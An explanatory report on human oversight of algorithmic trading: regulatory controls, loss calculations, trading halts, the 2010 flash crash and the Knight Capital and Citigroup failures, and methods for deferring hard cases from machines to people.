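An execution program is easier to supervise than a decision program because a person's order sets the correct total. If the order is to sell 200,000 shares and the program has sold 200,001, a simple check can detect the mistake. When a decision program buys 200,000 shares, the purchase may be a mistake or an excellent idea, and there is no order to compare it with. The firm can only limit how much the program may buy, based on how much it can afford to lose.

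Market making is a common example. A market maker's program might offer all day to buy a share at $49.99 and sell it at $50.01, and earn the difference. People choose which shares to trade and the largest number the firm may hold, but they don't choose the individual trades. The program could in principle keep trading if none of the staff came to work, whereas nobody would sell the 200,000 shares if the fund manager were absent.

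Many firms connect programs that decide what to trade to programs that carry out the orders. ESMA notes that some firms use deep learning or generative AI to produce trading signals, which older programs turn into orders, often without human intervention. In that case the parent order also comes from a machine, so checking the total against it shows only that the second program followed the first program's instructions. RTS 6 exempts decision programs from its testing requirements only if people carry out the resulting orders manually.

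### The controls

The controls differ mainly in what happens if nobody reacts.

| Control | What happens if nobody reacts | Kind of supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Hard block on price, size or value | The order never leaves the firm | Advance |
| Soft block | The order waits for the trader | Real-time, with the trader in the loop for that order |
| Message limit | The firm's system stops sending messages above the limit | Advance |
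| Limit on repeated executions | The program stays off | Advance, and a person must approve the restart |
| Real-time alert | The program continues | Real-time |
| Kill switch | The program continues | Real-time |
| Trading halt | Trading stops, then resumes after a set time | Advance, by the exchange |

**Price, size and value limits.** A price collar blocks orders too far from the current price. With a collar of 5%, the program could not offer the $50 shares for less than $47.50. RTS 6 requires collars to apply over a period of time as well as to single orders, because a program could otherwise push the price down in small steps that each pass the check. A size limit blocks an order for 30,000 shares when the correct number was 300. A value limit blocks mistaken orders that pass the size limit, such as an order for 300 shares of the wrong company at $5,000 each.

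Checking only the child orders would miss the error if someone typed 2,000,000 instead of 200,000, because each of the 6,667 orders the program sent would be a normal size. ESMA therefore expects firms to check the parent order, each child order and the running total, which also catches a program stuck in a loop.

A trader must not be able to get past a hard block, whether by changing the limit or by splitting the order. ESMA does not regard a block as hard if the trader can override it, even with a colleague's consent. The firm can still release a blocked order in exceptional cases, but RTS 6 requires the risk management function to verify it and a designated person to authorise it.

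Soft blocks have lower thresholds and warn the trader before an order reaches the hard limit. They are optional under EU rules, though ESMA strongly recommends them. It also advises firms to make the warning take some effort to dismiss, such as by having the trader retype the order. A trader who typed 20,000 shares instead of 2,000 may then notice the extra zero. Retyping does not catch a misunderstood instruction, because the trader will enter the same wrong number again.

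**Limits on messages and repetition.** Every new order, change and cancellation is a message to the exchange. A faulty program that places and cancels the same order thousands of times may never make a trade, but it can overload the exchange's systems, so firms must cap the number of messages. They must also count how often a strategy has run, and after a set number of executions the system switches it off until a designated member of staff switches it on again. The program normally runs with people on the loop, but it needs a person's approval to resume after this shutdown.

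**Real-time alerts.** RTS 6 requires both the trader in charge of the program and a risk function that does not report to that trader to monitor the trading. The head of the trading desk is not independent enough to fill the second role, according to ESMA, and an IT department lacks the power to challenge a trader. The monitoring system must produce an alert within five seconds of the event. By then the order that caused the alert may have found a buyer, in which case people can supervise only the rest of the sale in real time.

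**Kill switches.** A firm's kill switch must be able to cancel some or all of its orders on every exchange. The firm has to know which program and which trader each order came from. Otherwise, it would have to cancel all its orders to stop one faulty program. Cancelling orders does little if the program sends new ones a millisecond later, so the firm also needs a way to shut the program down. RTS 6 covers this in its rules on business continuity.

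A kill switch cannot undo completed trades, and using it can create a new risk. For example, a program may buy one oil company's shares while selling another's to limit the effect of oil price changes. If someone stops it halfway, the firm may own the first company's shares without having sold the second's, which leaves it more exposed to a fall in the oil price. People may therefore hesitate to use the switch, sometimes with good reason.

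### How much a faulty program loses

The firm's loss before it stops a faulty program is roughly

loss = loss per second × (time to detect + time to act)

Suppose the program finishes selling the 200,000 shares but gets stuck in a loop and sells another 3,000 shares a second. The firm later has to buy each of these extra shares back for 20 cents more than it received, so it loses $600 a second. An alert appears after 5 seconds, and the trader notices it 25 seconds later. The trader then needs 80 seconds to work out what is wrong and 10 seconds to stop the program. Detection takes 30 seconds and action takes 90, so the firm loses 120 × $600 = $72,000.

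| What stops the program | Time after the error begins | Extra shares sold | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A limit of 200,000 shares on the whole sale | None | None | None |
| A limit of 250,000 shares | 17 seconds | 50,000 | $10,000 |
| The trader | 2 minutes | 360,000 | $72,000 |
| The risk team, while the trader is away | 5 minutes | 900,000 | $180,000 |
| A limit of 2,000,000 shares | 10 minutes | 1,800,000 | $360,000 |

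An alert after one second instead of five would save the firm only $2,400, because the risk team spends most of the two minutes noticing the alert and understanding the problem. A good limit on the total prevents nearly all of the loss because it works without waiting for anyone to do either. The limit of 2,000,000 shares is useless in practice, since even a slow risk team would stop the program before it reached the limit.

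The formula treats the loss per second as constant, but a program that keeps selling usually pushes the price down and loses more on each share. Suppose the gap between the selling price and the later buying price starts at zero and widens steadily to 40 cents after two minutes. The average gap is still 20 cents and the loss is still $72,000. If the program runs for another two minutes and the gap keeps widening at the same rate, it loses another $216,000, three times as much as in the first two minutes.

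The loss may also grow after the program has stopped, because the firm has sold 360,000 shares too many and needs to buy them back. Each 10-cent rise in the price before then adds $36,000 to the loss.

### What the rules demand

RTS 6 regulates every stage of a trading program's development and use. Before using a program, a firm must test it away from the live market and have a person chosen by senior management authorise its use. The firm must also set limits on the orders the program sends and the positions it can build up.

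Once a year, the firm assesses its own programs and controls. The risk management function writes a report, any internal auditors check it, and senior management approves it. As part of the assessment, the firm tests whether its systems could handle twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months.

The main rule in the United States is the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). It applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or let their customers do so. The broker must reject orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, orders with an unreasonable price or size, and apparent duplicates. The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of these financial limits, so customers cannot raise them. It must also review the controls at least once a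 year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

The American rule is less detailed about human monitoring. It requires that surveillance staff receive immediate reports of completed trades, but it sets no five-second deadline for alerts and does not mention a kill switch. It also does not specify how high or low the limits should be. According to a law firm's note on Mondaq, the regulator's staff explained in 2014 that choosing a threshold takes "reasonable business judgment".

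National regulators can use ESMA's briefing when they inspect firms, but it is not binding. The briefing followed a 2024 review of firms' controls by ESMA and the national regulators. They carried out the review after an error at Citigroup started a flash crash in the Nordic markets in 2022. Most firms already had controls that act before an order is sent, but ESMA found that their practices often differed and were "not always robust".

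The British review was more reassuring. The FCA found that all ten firms it reviewed, which trade with their own money, had adequate controls on outgoing orders. Most also introduced new programs slowly, and some began with small pilot trades. The weaknesses mostly concerned people. In some cases the firm had not clearly defined who was responsible for a control, and some compliance staff did not understand the controls well. The FCA later disclosed, in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), that it had required two firms to formally attest to their progress.

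The FCA reviewed ten firms, which is a small sample. It describes reading their self-assessments, requesting data and meeting them, but not sending faulty orders through their systems to test the controls. The review is therefore decent evidence that the controls exist but weaker evidence that they work.

### Loose limits, too many alerts and gradual changes

A firm can have every control the rules require but set the limits so high that they have no effect. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* lists this among the problems the regulator has found at American brokers. Some brokers excluded certain types of order from the price checks or let an exchange choose their limits. Others had no adequate procedure for ensuring that temporary increases in customers' credit limits ended on time.

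Firms have an understandable reason to prefer loose limits. Suppose one order in a million is wrong, and a tight limit would catch it but also block one correct order in 10,000. The firm would then interrupt 100 correct orders for each wrong one, and traders would complain every week. A loose limit causes no trouble until a disastrous order gets through. The tight limit may still be the better choice, because one wrong order can cost far more than 100 delayed ones.

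ESMA expects firms to record how often each control blocks an order. A limit that has blocked nothing all year may be too loose, or the programs may have sent no wrong orders. The firm can check the limit by running deliberately wrong orders through a test system, much as a hospital could plant errors in a doctor's queue. This is easier in trading because software controls, unlike doctors, don't become suspicious or tired. FINRA recommends checking whether the limits would stop a wrong order in different situations, such as a large order for a share that few people trade.

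The people who read the alerts get tired. Suppose a desk runs 50 programs and each produces eight alerts in a trading day of six and a half hours. That makes 400 alerts, or about one a minute. If a proper check takes two minutes, two people doing nothing else could not quite keep up. They would have to skim, and the alert about a faulty program would get the same few seconds as the others. Raising the thresholds reduces the number of alerts but delays the first sign of a problem.

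Direct evidence on this point is thin. The FCA found that at some firms a few people had to deal with a very large number of alerts, but these were alerts about possible market abuse, which staff can investigate the next day. Delays are more dangerous with live trading alerts. Two of the regulators' suggestions would help somewhat. ESMA wants several soft blocks in a row to set off a separate alert, so that monitoring staff know where to look first. FINRA approves of brokers that make staff write down why they released an order and have a supervisor review the reasons. This after-the-fact supervision discourages staff from dismissing every warning by habit.

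Programs that learn complicate the rule that a firm must retest a program after a "material change". ESMA warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large one without any of them counting as material. If a model updates itself every night and its typical order grows by 1% each time, its orders will have doubled in size after 70 trading days. A firm that retests only when a new version differs from the previous day's by more than 10% will never retest this model, while a firm that compares each version with the last one it tested will retest it on the tenth day.

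ESMA also suggests that firms consider retesting whenever they retrain a machine learning component. For a model that retrains every night, a full test each time may be impractical, so a comparison with the last tested version seems more realistic. Some firms in the British review look for changes that staff should have classified as material but did not. Fixed limits on size and price also help, since they apply to the orders however the model has changed. They would not catch a model that gradually gets worse at choosing shares while its orders remain normal in size and price. (AI used for trading is currently not among the high-risk uses in the EU's AI Act, so the financial rules matter most here.)

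### Trading halts

Exchanges have their own controls, which apply to everyone. In the United States, all share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%, according to *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a page for investors. These pauses don't apply from 3:25 p.m. onwards, 35 minutes before the market closes. A 20% fall at any time ends trading for the day.

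Single shares also have price limits. For a $50 share in a large American company, trades normally have to stay within 5% of the average price over the previous five minutes. If the price reaches the edge of that band and does not come back within 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes. Because the average moves with the price, a share can lose a fifth of its value over a few hours without a pause. The faulty program in the example would not cause a pause either, because after four minutes it would have pushed the price down by only 80 cents, or 1.6%. Halts protect the market from extreme moves, so a firm cannot rely on them to catch its own mistakes.

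A halt of five or fifteen minutes gives a trader enough time to read the news, find a faulty program and cancel its orders, none of which is possible while prices change every millisecond. In Europe, trading usually resumes with an auction, which collects orders for a while and then sets one price for all of them.

Evidence from the EU suggests that a trading halt on the main exchange also reduces trading on other exchanges, rather than moving trading to them. In *Market impacts of circuit breakers*, Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues (2020) studied halts between April and December 2016 in a sample of 10,000 shares and other financial instruments. Other exchanges often kept trading open in the halted instrument, but trading there fell drastically because investors waited for the main exchange to set a new price.

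Prices also moved less after the halts, though the gap between buying and selling prices widened, which makes trading more expensive. Prices would probably have settled somewhat even without a halt, since halts follow unusually large price moves and most such moves are short.

A more serious objection is that halts can hasten the fall they are meant to stop. Investors who fear being unable to sell during a halt may sell before it starts, which pushes the price towards the level that triggers it. Economists call this the magnet effect. China seemed to provide an example in January 2016, when it introduced a 15-minute halt after a fall of 5% and closed the market for the day after a fall of 7%. Only two percentage points separated the thresholds, so after the first halt investors had good reason to sell before the market reached the second. The halts stopped trading on two of the first four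 days, and China quickly abolished them. According to *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, they failed to stabilise the market and delayed the adjustment of prices to new information.

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, built a mathematical model of the magnet effect and tested it. According to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, they used trades in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020 and measured how far the market was from the next halt. Prices became more volatile as the market approached the threshold, and volatility rose faster close to it. This fits the theory, but the market comes near a 7% fall only on very bad days, when prices would probably be volatile even without a threshold.

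Most of the direct evidence on market-wide halts comes from March 2020, when fears about COVID-19 caused four of them in ten days. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. The World Federation of Exchanges also reported evidence that such safeguards worked in American markets. Both bodies have a stake in whether the halts work, since exchanges run them and the working group consisted of exchanges, FINRA and advisers from large trading and investment firms.

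The working group's timeline shows that some of these halts provide little evidence about a magnet effect. On 16 March the index crossed the 7% threshold one second after the market opened, before most of its stocks had started trading. Traders in the stock market had no time to rush to sell before the halt. Any rush would have happened in the futures market, where prices had already fallen to their own limit overnight.

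*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that the March 2020 halts made shares more volatile immediately after trading resumed, but also increased trading, especially purchases of the shares that had fallen most. The European halts had calmer results, perhaps because they applied to individual instruments. Guillaumie and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that halts work best when prices have moved for no good reason, and less well when there is real news. A halt suits a mistaken order in one share because buyers can return once they see that nothing has happened to the company. In a pandemic, the cause of the fall remains after a 15-minute halt.

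## Three trading failures and what the people involved could do

In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, American shares plunged and mostly rebounded within about half an hour. Prices began to recover just after a five-second pause in trading. Regulators investigated that crash and two later failures, at Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022, closely enough to establish much of what people could have seen and stopped. The programs involved carried out orders by fixed rules and did not choose their own investments. Most of the trouble came from how people had set up those rules and the limits around them.

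### The crash of 6 May 2010

The main official account is a joint report by staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulate American share and futures markets. They released it on 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes its findings at length.

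Prices were already volatile and buyers were becoming scarce when a fund company began selling E-mini contracts, futures whose value follows the S&P 500 share index, at 2:32 p.m. New York time. It wanted to sell 75,000 of them, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The joint report did not name the company, but the press widely identified it as Waddell & Reed, an asset manager in Kansas, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

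The company chose a program that was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. People were therefore in the loop for the sale as a whole and at most on the loop for the individual orders.

A volume rule normally keeps a large seller from swamping the market, because the program sells less when few others are trading. But volume also rises when traders get rid of what they have just bought. Suppose the program sells 100 contracts to a dealer, who sells them to a second, who sells them to a third. Volume has risen by 300, although only 100 contracts need a lasting owner. The program then sells another 27 contracts, instead of the 9 it would have sold if the first dealer had kept the original 100.

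In the first 13 minutes, the program sold about 35,000 contracts, or 2,700 a minute. By 2:45:28 p.m., buyers' waiting orders totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the amount at the start of the day. At its average pace, the program alone could have filled them in 23 seconds.

At that moment the futures exchange's software paused trading. This safeguard triggers when a cascade of automatic orders would push the E-mini outside a set range, which was then 6 index points, or about 0.5%. For five seconds people and programs could place, change and cancel orders, but nobody could trade. An auction then set a new starting price. Prices steadied and soon began to rise. Programs probably placed many of the new buy orders, because five seconds is too short for most people to work out what is happening. The pause may well have helped, but buyers might have returned without it.

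The pause applied to the futures, but many individual shares kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds were made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Many of the sell orders were small investors' stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a level set in advance. These orders did not set the lowest price the investors would accept. By 3:08 p.m. most prices were back to normal. The Los Angeles Times (2010) reported that the Dow Jones index, which had been down nearly 1,000 points, ended the day 347 points lower.

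Thirteen minutes is long enough for someone to notice falling prices and stop a program. But this program had not malfunctioned, so comparing its orders with its instructions would have revealed no error. A minimum sale price would have stopped the selling even if nobody was watching, though it would have left the fund partly unprotected.

According to the joint report, the same company had made a similar sale within the previous year, using manual trading and programs that took account of price and time. In that earlier sale, selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours. James Angel, a finance professor at Georgetown University, told the Los Angeles Times that the 2010 trade was "a case of sloppy order execution".

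### How far the selling program caused the crash

CME, which runs the futures exchange, objected that the 75,000 contracts made up only 1.3% of that day's E-mini volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program was selling. It also considered the orders legitimate and said that market sentiment had been evident well before they were placed.

These percentages understate the sale's importance, because volume counts a contract again each time dealers pass it on. Kirilenko and colleagues studied traders who usually buy and resell within the day, including high-frequency traders. Over four days, including the day of the crash, these traders' combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts. The program sold nearly six times as many before the pause. Other investors had to buy the rest, and because they were nervous, they would do so only at a much lower price. Some of them bought the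 futures and sold shares at the same time, which spread the fall to the stock market.

A better argument in the program's defence is that it sold 40,000 contracts, more than half of its total, after the pause, while prices were mostly recovering. Heavy selling therefore did not always push the price down, and the number of willing buyers mattered at least as much.

In another paper called *The Flash Crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) argue that the link between the E-mini and a fund that tracks the same index may have broken down. Traders normally buy whichever of the two is cheaper and sell the other, which brings the stock market's buyers to the futures market. If this trading stopped, the program could sell only to a much smaller group of buyers.

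Nanex, a company that sells market data, argued that the program only placed orders that waited for a buyer. If so, other sellers must have driven the price down. But Menkveld and Yueshen studied the program's trades and found that half of its orders were market orders, which sell immediately at the best price available. This is strong evidence against Nanex's claim, though other sellers may still have contributed. In 2015, US authorities charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large E-mini orders that he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash.

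High-frequency traders also received much of the blame. Kirilenko and colleagues found that these traders did not change their pattern of buying and selling when prices fell, so a sudden change in their behaviour probably did not cause the crash. The program was probably an important cause, but the same sale might have done little damage on a calmer day.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about 10% of all trading in listed American shares. In about 45 minutes, one of its programs bought and sold so many shares by mistake that the firm ultimately lost more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the error to code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. (Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.)

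The old code, called Power Peg, was part of the program that split customers' orders into child orders and sent them to exchanges. Power Peg originally included a counter that stopped it once a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors. The new code used the same on-off setting that had once activated Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and Knight had no rule requiring a colleague to check the work. On that server the setting still switched on Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter.

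The best chance to prevent the loss came before the market opened. From 8:01 a.m., Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails with the error message "Power Peg disabled". But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and recipients generally didn't read them. Nobody acted on them before trading started at 9:30 a.m. or used them afterwards to find the fault.

The faulty server then received 212 customer orders and sent millions of child orders in response. These resulted in more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 1,500 trades a second. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it did not pass this information to the program sending the child orders.

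Senior staff saw at the opening that a large position was building up in one of the firm's accounts, but this account collected trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the shares were coming from. Their monitoring software didn't send automatic alerts about the firm's exposure or display the limits, which the person watching had to know by heart. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, so some of its figures were wrong.

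Knight's staff were on the loop, but they had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. The technology team looked for the fault while the program went on trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This was understandable because the new code had only just come into use, but removing it activated Power Peg on those servers too and made the problem worse. The SEC's order does not explain how Knight finally stopped the trading.

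The average loss was

$460 million / 45 minutes = $10.2 million a minute

or about $170,000 a second. Part of the loss may have arisen later, while Knight was getting rid of the shares. When the orders stopped, it had bought about $3.5 billion more of some shares than it had sold, and sold about $3.15 billion more of others than it had bought.

Knight already had a $2 million limit on the account where the shares accumulated, but had not connected it to any control that could block orders. Doing so could have prevented nearly all of the loss. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a working block would have stopped the program in about a second. At the same loss of 7 cents per dollar of shares, Knight would have lost roughly $140,000.

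Knight had a price limit, but it did not cover orders like these 212, which arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction. One of its trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when they lost too much money. The firm therefore knew how to build such a control but had not applied it to the program that sent out the orders.

Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks accidentally used test data to quote live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system but did not broadly examine whether its other systems could send wrong orders. In 2013 it agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's case over the August 2012 loss. This was the first case the SEC had brought under the Market Access Rule (SEC, 2013).

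### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

At Citigroup, a person made the error and then approved the resulting order twice. Two British regulators, the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), each published detailed findings in a *Final Notice* (2024). The PRA is the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks.

A trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of the risk from a client's trade. It was a public holiday in Britain, and a tool for preparing such orders was unavailable, so the trader entered the sale directly into the order system. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for dollars. One unit cost about $7,700, so the order came to $444 billion.

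The trader checked the total, but in a field that relied on a broken price feed. The software used a price of −1 instead, so the field showed −58,000,000. Apart from the minus sign, this was the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

| Time | What happened | Orders still going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 08:54 | The trader enters the order | $444 billion |
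| 08:56 | Hard blocks stop 58 of the 349 share orders, and the trader overrides the other warnings | $196 billion |
| 08:56 | The trader confirms the rest, and the trading system rejects seven more orders | $189 billion |
| From 08:56:40 | The program begins to sell, and automatic controls suspend 242 orders along the way | $24.6 billion |
| 09:07 | The trader notices that something is wrong | |
| 09:10:30 | The trader cancels the order | None, but Citigroup has sold $1.4 billion of shares |

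The warning window listed 711 messages but showed only 18 at a time. According to the PRA, 65 were hard blocks and the rest were soft blocks. The trader could click "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all" without scrolling down. Reading every message at three seconds each would have taken 35 minutes. The most useful one, about the total value of the order, was at the bottom of the list, and it didn't give the total because the software lacked the price data to calculate it.

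Traders were also used to dismissing this window. After a smaller incident on the same desk in November 2020, a trader said the window appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. Three months earlier, Citigroup's internal auditors had reported that nobody monitored whether traders had good reason to override soft blocks in this system.

The trader's next mistake, at the confirmation window, is harder to blame on the software's design. The window showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The program would have sold nothing without that click, so the trader had as much time as they wanted to check the total. Asking the trader to type the intended total would probably have worked better, because they would have entered 58 million and the software could have rejected the order when the numbers didn't match.

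Citigroup also had people who were supposed to supervise the trading in real time. Within six seconds, their screen received 284 alerts about unusually large orders, all traceable to one desk and one trader. But the usual team was on leave and had handed over at 08:48 to colleagues who normally watched clients' orders. These colleagues saw the market fall, called other trading desks and read the news to find out why, but did not at first connect the fall with Citigroup. A separate risk team used software that had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed about the problem at 09:31, twenty minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later when nobody had replied.

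The trader noticed the problem by luck, while checking whether a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade. The risk system showed a fast-growing bet of $800 million against shares, when it should have shown Citigroup with a bet of about $1.1 billion on rising prices. The trader then found the mistake and cancelled the order after several attempts.

By then the program had been selling in 13 countries for almost 14 minutes. In the first five minutes of selling, an index of European shares outside Britain fell to just over 4% below its previous close. Citigroup's mistaken sales were very probably the main cause, because prices fell for only a few minutes and in the same markets where it was selling, though the FCA wrote only that the sales "coincided" with the drop. Citigroup lost $48 million, or about $3.5 million a minute. The two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million, according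 to the Bank of England.

The automatic controls limited the damage. The hard blocks stopped 56% of the order's value from reaching the trading program, which spread the remaining sales over the day. But some limits were too loose. One control suspended sales of a share only after its price had moved by 15%. Citigroup had raised this threshold from 5% when markets became volatile in March 2020 and had not reviewed it since. On the day of the error, the control suspended only eight orders.

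### Missing signals and loose limits

A year earlier, Citigroup had a failure more like Knight's. In May 2021, a client's order caused one of its programs to send about 600 orders a second to an exchange. The exchange noticed at 14:27, and Citigroup's IT staff stopped the program by 14:45, after it had sent more than a million orders. At that rate, the program must have been running for about 12 minutes before the exchange noticed. The PRA explains that a software bug had switched off the control against duplicate orders. Supervisors received no warning because the alert would have come from the same control.

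| | Flash crash, 2010 | Knight, 2012 | Citigroup, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's role | Chose the program and its settings | Supervised the program | One trader approved the order; two teams supervised the selling |
| What they could see | Falling prices | Unread emails, then a growing position with no clear source | 711 warnings, the correct total, and alerts about 284 large orders |
| What they could stop | The program's remaining sales | The program, once they had found it or disconnected it | The whole order before approval; the unsold part afterwards |
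| Time from the first order to the end of the problem | 13 minutes until the pause | About 45 minutes | Almost 14 minutes |
| What ended it | An automatic pause preceded the recovery | Knight stopped the orders, with no automatic limit to help | The trader, after automatic controls had stopped most of the order |
| A limit that would have helped | A lowest price | A working block at $2 million | A hard block on the total |

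Knight's supervisors needed a clearer signal, because every minute they spent looking for the fault cost millions. More time would probably not have helped the Citigroup trader, who believed the order was correct and had learned that warnings seldom mattered. The trader's position was similar to that of the doctors who accepted a machine's wrong recommendation, except that the trader trusted their own typing more than the machine's warnings. At both firms, a tight automatic limit would have worked without anyone noticing the problem first.

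Within two weeks of the error, Citigroup cut the hard limit for a single share order from $2 billion to $250 million and returned the price control to 5%. It also introduced a hard limit of $4 billion on the total value of an order like the trader's. Its New York desk had had this kind of limit since 2013, and the FCA concluded that such a limit would have prevented the incident. But $4 billion is 69 times what the trader meant to sell and nearly three times what Citigroup sold by mistake. If a typing error turned $58 million into $3 billion, this limit would not block the order, and Citigroup would have to rely on its smaller limits and on the trader reading the warnings.

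## Sending routine cases to the machine and hard cases to people

People who have to check everything soon start checking carelessly, as the Citigroup trader did with 711 warnings. A mixed process can avoid this by letting the machine decide routine cases and passing the hard ones to a person. Suppose the machine from the earlier example, which is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases, can pick out 200 hard cases that contain 40 of its errors. If the doctor who catches 60% of errors and overturns 3% of correct recommendations reviews only those 200, the final decisions will contain about 31 errors. By the review formula, checking all 1,000 would leave about 48 errors and take five times as long.

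### When a person is worth the cost

The theory began with programs that sort items into classes and can "reject" an item instead of guessing. C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described the best rule for such a program. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits Chow with a model in which each error has a penalty and each rejection has a smaller one. The program should therefore reject an item when the expected penalty for guessing is higher than the penalty for rejecting it.

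In a hospital or a trading firm, a person takes the rejected case and may get it wrong too. Suppose an error costs *L* and the person's time costs *c*. For a particular case, the machine errs with probability *m* and the person with probability *h*. Then

expected cost if the machine decides = *mL*

expected cost if the person decides = *c* + *hL*

The person is the cheaper choice when *mL* is greater than *c* + *hL*. Dividing by *L* gives the rule: send the case to the person when

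*m* > *h* + *c*/*L*

If the person never errs, *h* is zero and this is the rule for rejection again.

| | Treatment decision | Small trade |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an error (*L*) | $10,000 | $20 |
| Cost of human handling (*c*) | $50 | $1 |
| Person's chance of error (*h*) | 2% | 2% |
| Threshold (*h* + *c*/*L*) | 2.5% | 7% |
| Expected cost if the machine has a 4% chance of error | $400 | $0.80 |
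| Expected cost if the person decides | $250 | $1.40 |

With the same 4% chance of error, the treatment decision should go to a doctor and the trade should stay with the program.

The rule assigns a case according to how much better a person would do on it than the machine, so some hard cases stay with the machine. If a scan is so ambiguous that the machine and the radiologist would each be wrong 30% of the time, paying the radiologist to read it gains nothing.

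### What delay adds to the cost

In trading, *c* also includes the cost of waiting. Moallemi and Sağlam (2013), in *The Cost of Latency in High-Frequency Trading*, modelled someone who wants to sell a share within seconds. A patient seller can ask for a little more than buyers are currently offering and adjust the price as the market moves. A slow seller can't adjust in time, so they have to ask for less to be safe. For short delays, the share of the patient seller's gain that this costs is roughly

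*r* × √ln(1/(2π*r*²))

where *r* is the typical price move during the delay, divided by the gap between the buying and selling prices. For Goldman Sachs shares on 4 January 2010, the gap was 5.8 cents and the price typically moved about 0.9 cents in half a second, which gives a loss of about 21%.

Moallemi and Sağlam treated half a second as the pace of a very fast human trader. At 5 milliseconds, the loss was only about 5%. The patient seller's gain was about 5 cents a share, so the human's slowness cost roughly 0.75 cents a share, or $2.25 on an order for 300 shares. Adding that $2.25 to the $1 in the example raises the threshold for the small trade from 7% to about 18%. If human handling cost more than $19.60, letting through an order that was certain to be wrong would be cheaper.

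Waiting for a person probably costs more than the estimate, because judging an order takes longer than half a second and the estimate leaves out losses to faster competitors. The fund manager's original decision to sell is different, because a mistake there costs far more and taking an hour to think may cost little.

### Learning where a particular person errs

The rule requires a value of *h* for each case, and people have different weaknesses. One radiologist may be excellent at spotting fractures but miss early pneumonia. In "learning to defer", researchers train the system on cases that include both the correct answer and the answer a particular person gave. The system learns to answer cases itself and to score how suitable each case is for that person. Training raises the score for cases like those the person got right. The standard version hands over a case whenever the person is at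 least as likely to be right as the machine, which is the rule above with *c* set to zero.

The share of cases a system hands to people depends a good deal on the method. In *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022) also accounted for uncertainty in the machine's own estimates. When diagnosing fluid around the lungs from X-rays, their system deferred 36% of patients to people, compared with 69% for an earlier method. Both scored the same on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms.

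Most systems that send hard cases to people assume that a person is equally reliable all day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms in which the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. The paper's system learns how a person's accuracy usually changes over a session and tracks whether the person's recent answers were right. It hands over fewer cases as the person tires.

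This system beat standard learning to defer in all three tests. Its accuracy was 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points higher at classifying everyday photographs and 0.9 to 1.4 points higher at detecting hate speech. The chest X-ray test used a score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The system scored 0.84 instead of 0.79 with one simulated radiologist and 0.81 instead of 0.77 with another. But the researchers exaggerated the simulated radiologists' fatigue to make the methods easier to tell apart. They used real people's answers only for the photographs, where the gains were similar but statistically clear for just two of the three people.

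In the photograph test, most of the gain came from knowing the usual pattern of fatigue. Withholding all feedback about the person's answers reduced performance by at most 0.36 points. A hospital might therefore get much of the benefit simply by sending radiologists fewer borderline cases late in the morning. Feedback mattered more when a person departed from their usual pattern. However, the system gets this feedback only on the cases it hands over, so if it stops sending cases to a tired radiologist, it cannot detect when the radiologist has recovered after lunch. Mou and colleagues suggest handing over an occasional case to check.

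Handing a case over completely to a person can also waste the machine's information. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives a mathematical example in which combining the machine's information with the expert's is more accurate than letting either decide alone. In cancer treatment, for instance, an oncologist may know that a patient tolerated a similar drug badly, while a program has a better estimate of the risk that the cancer returns.

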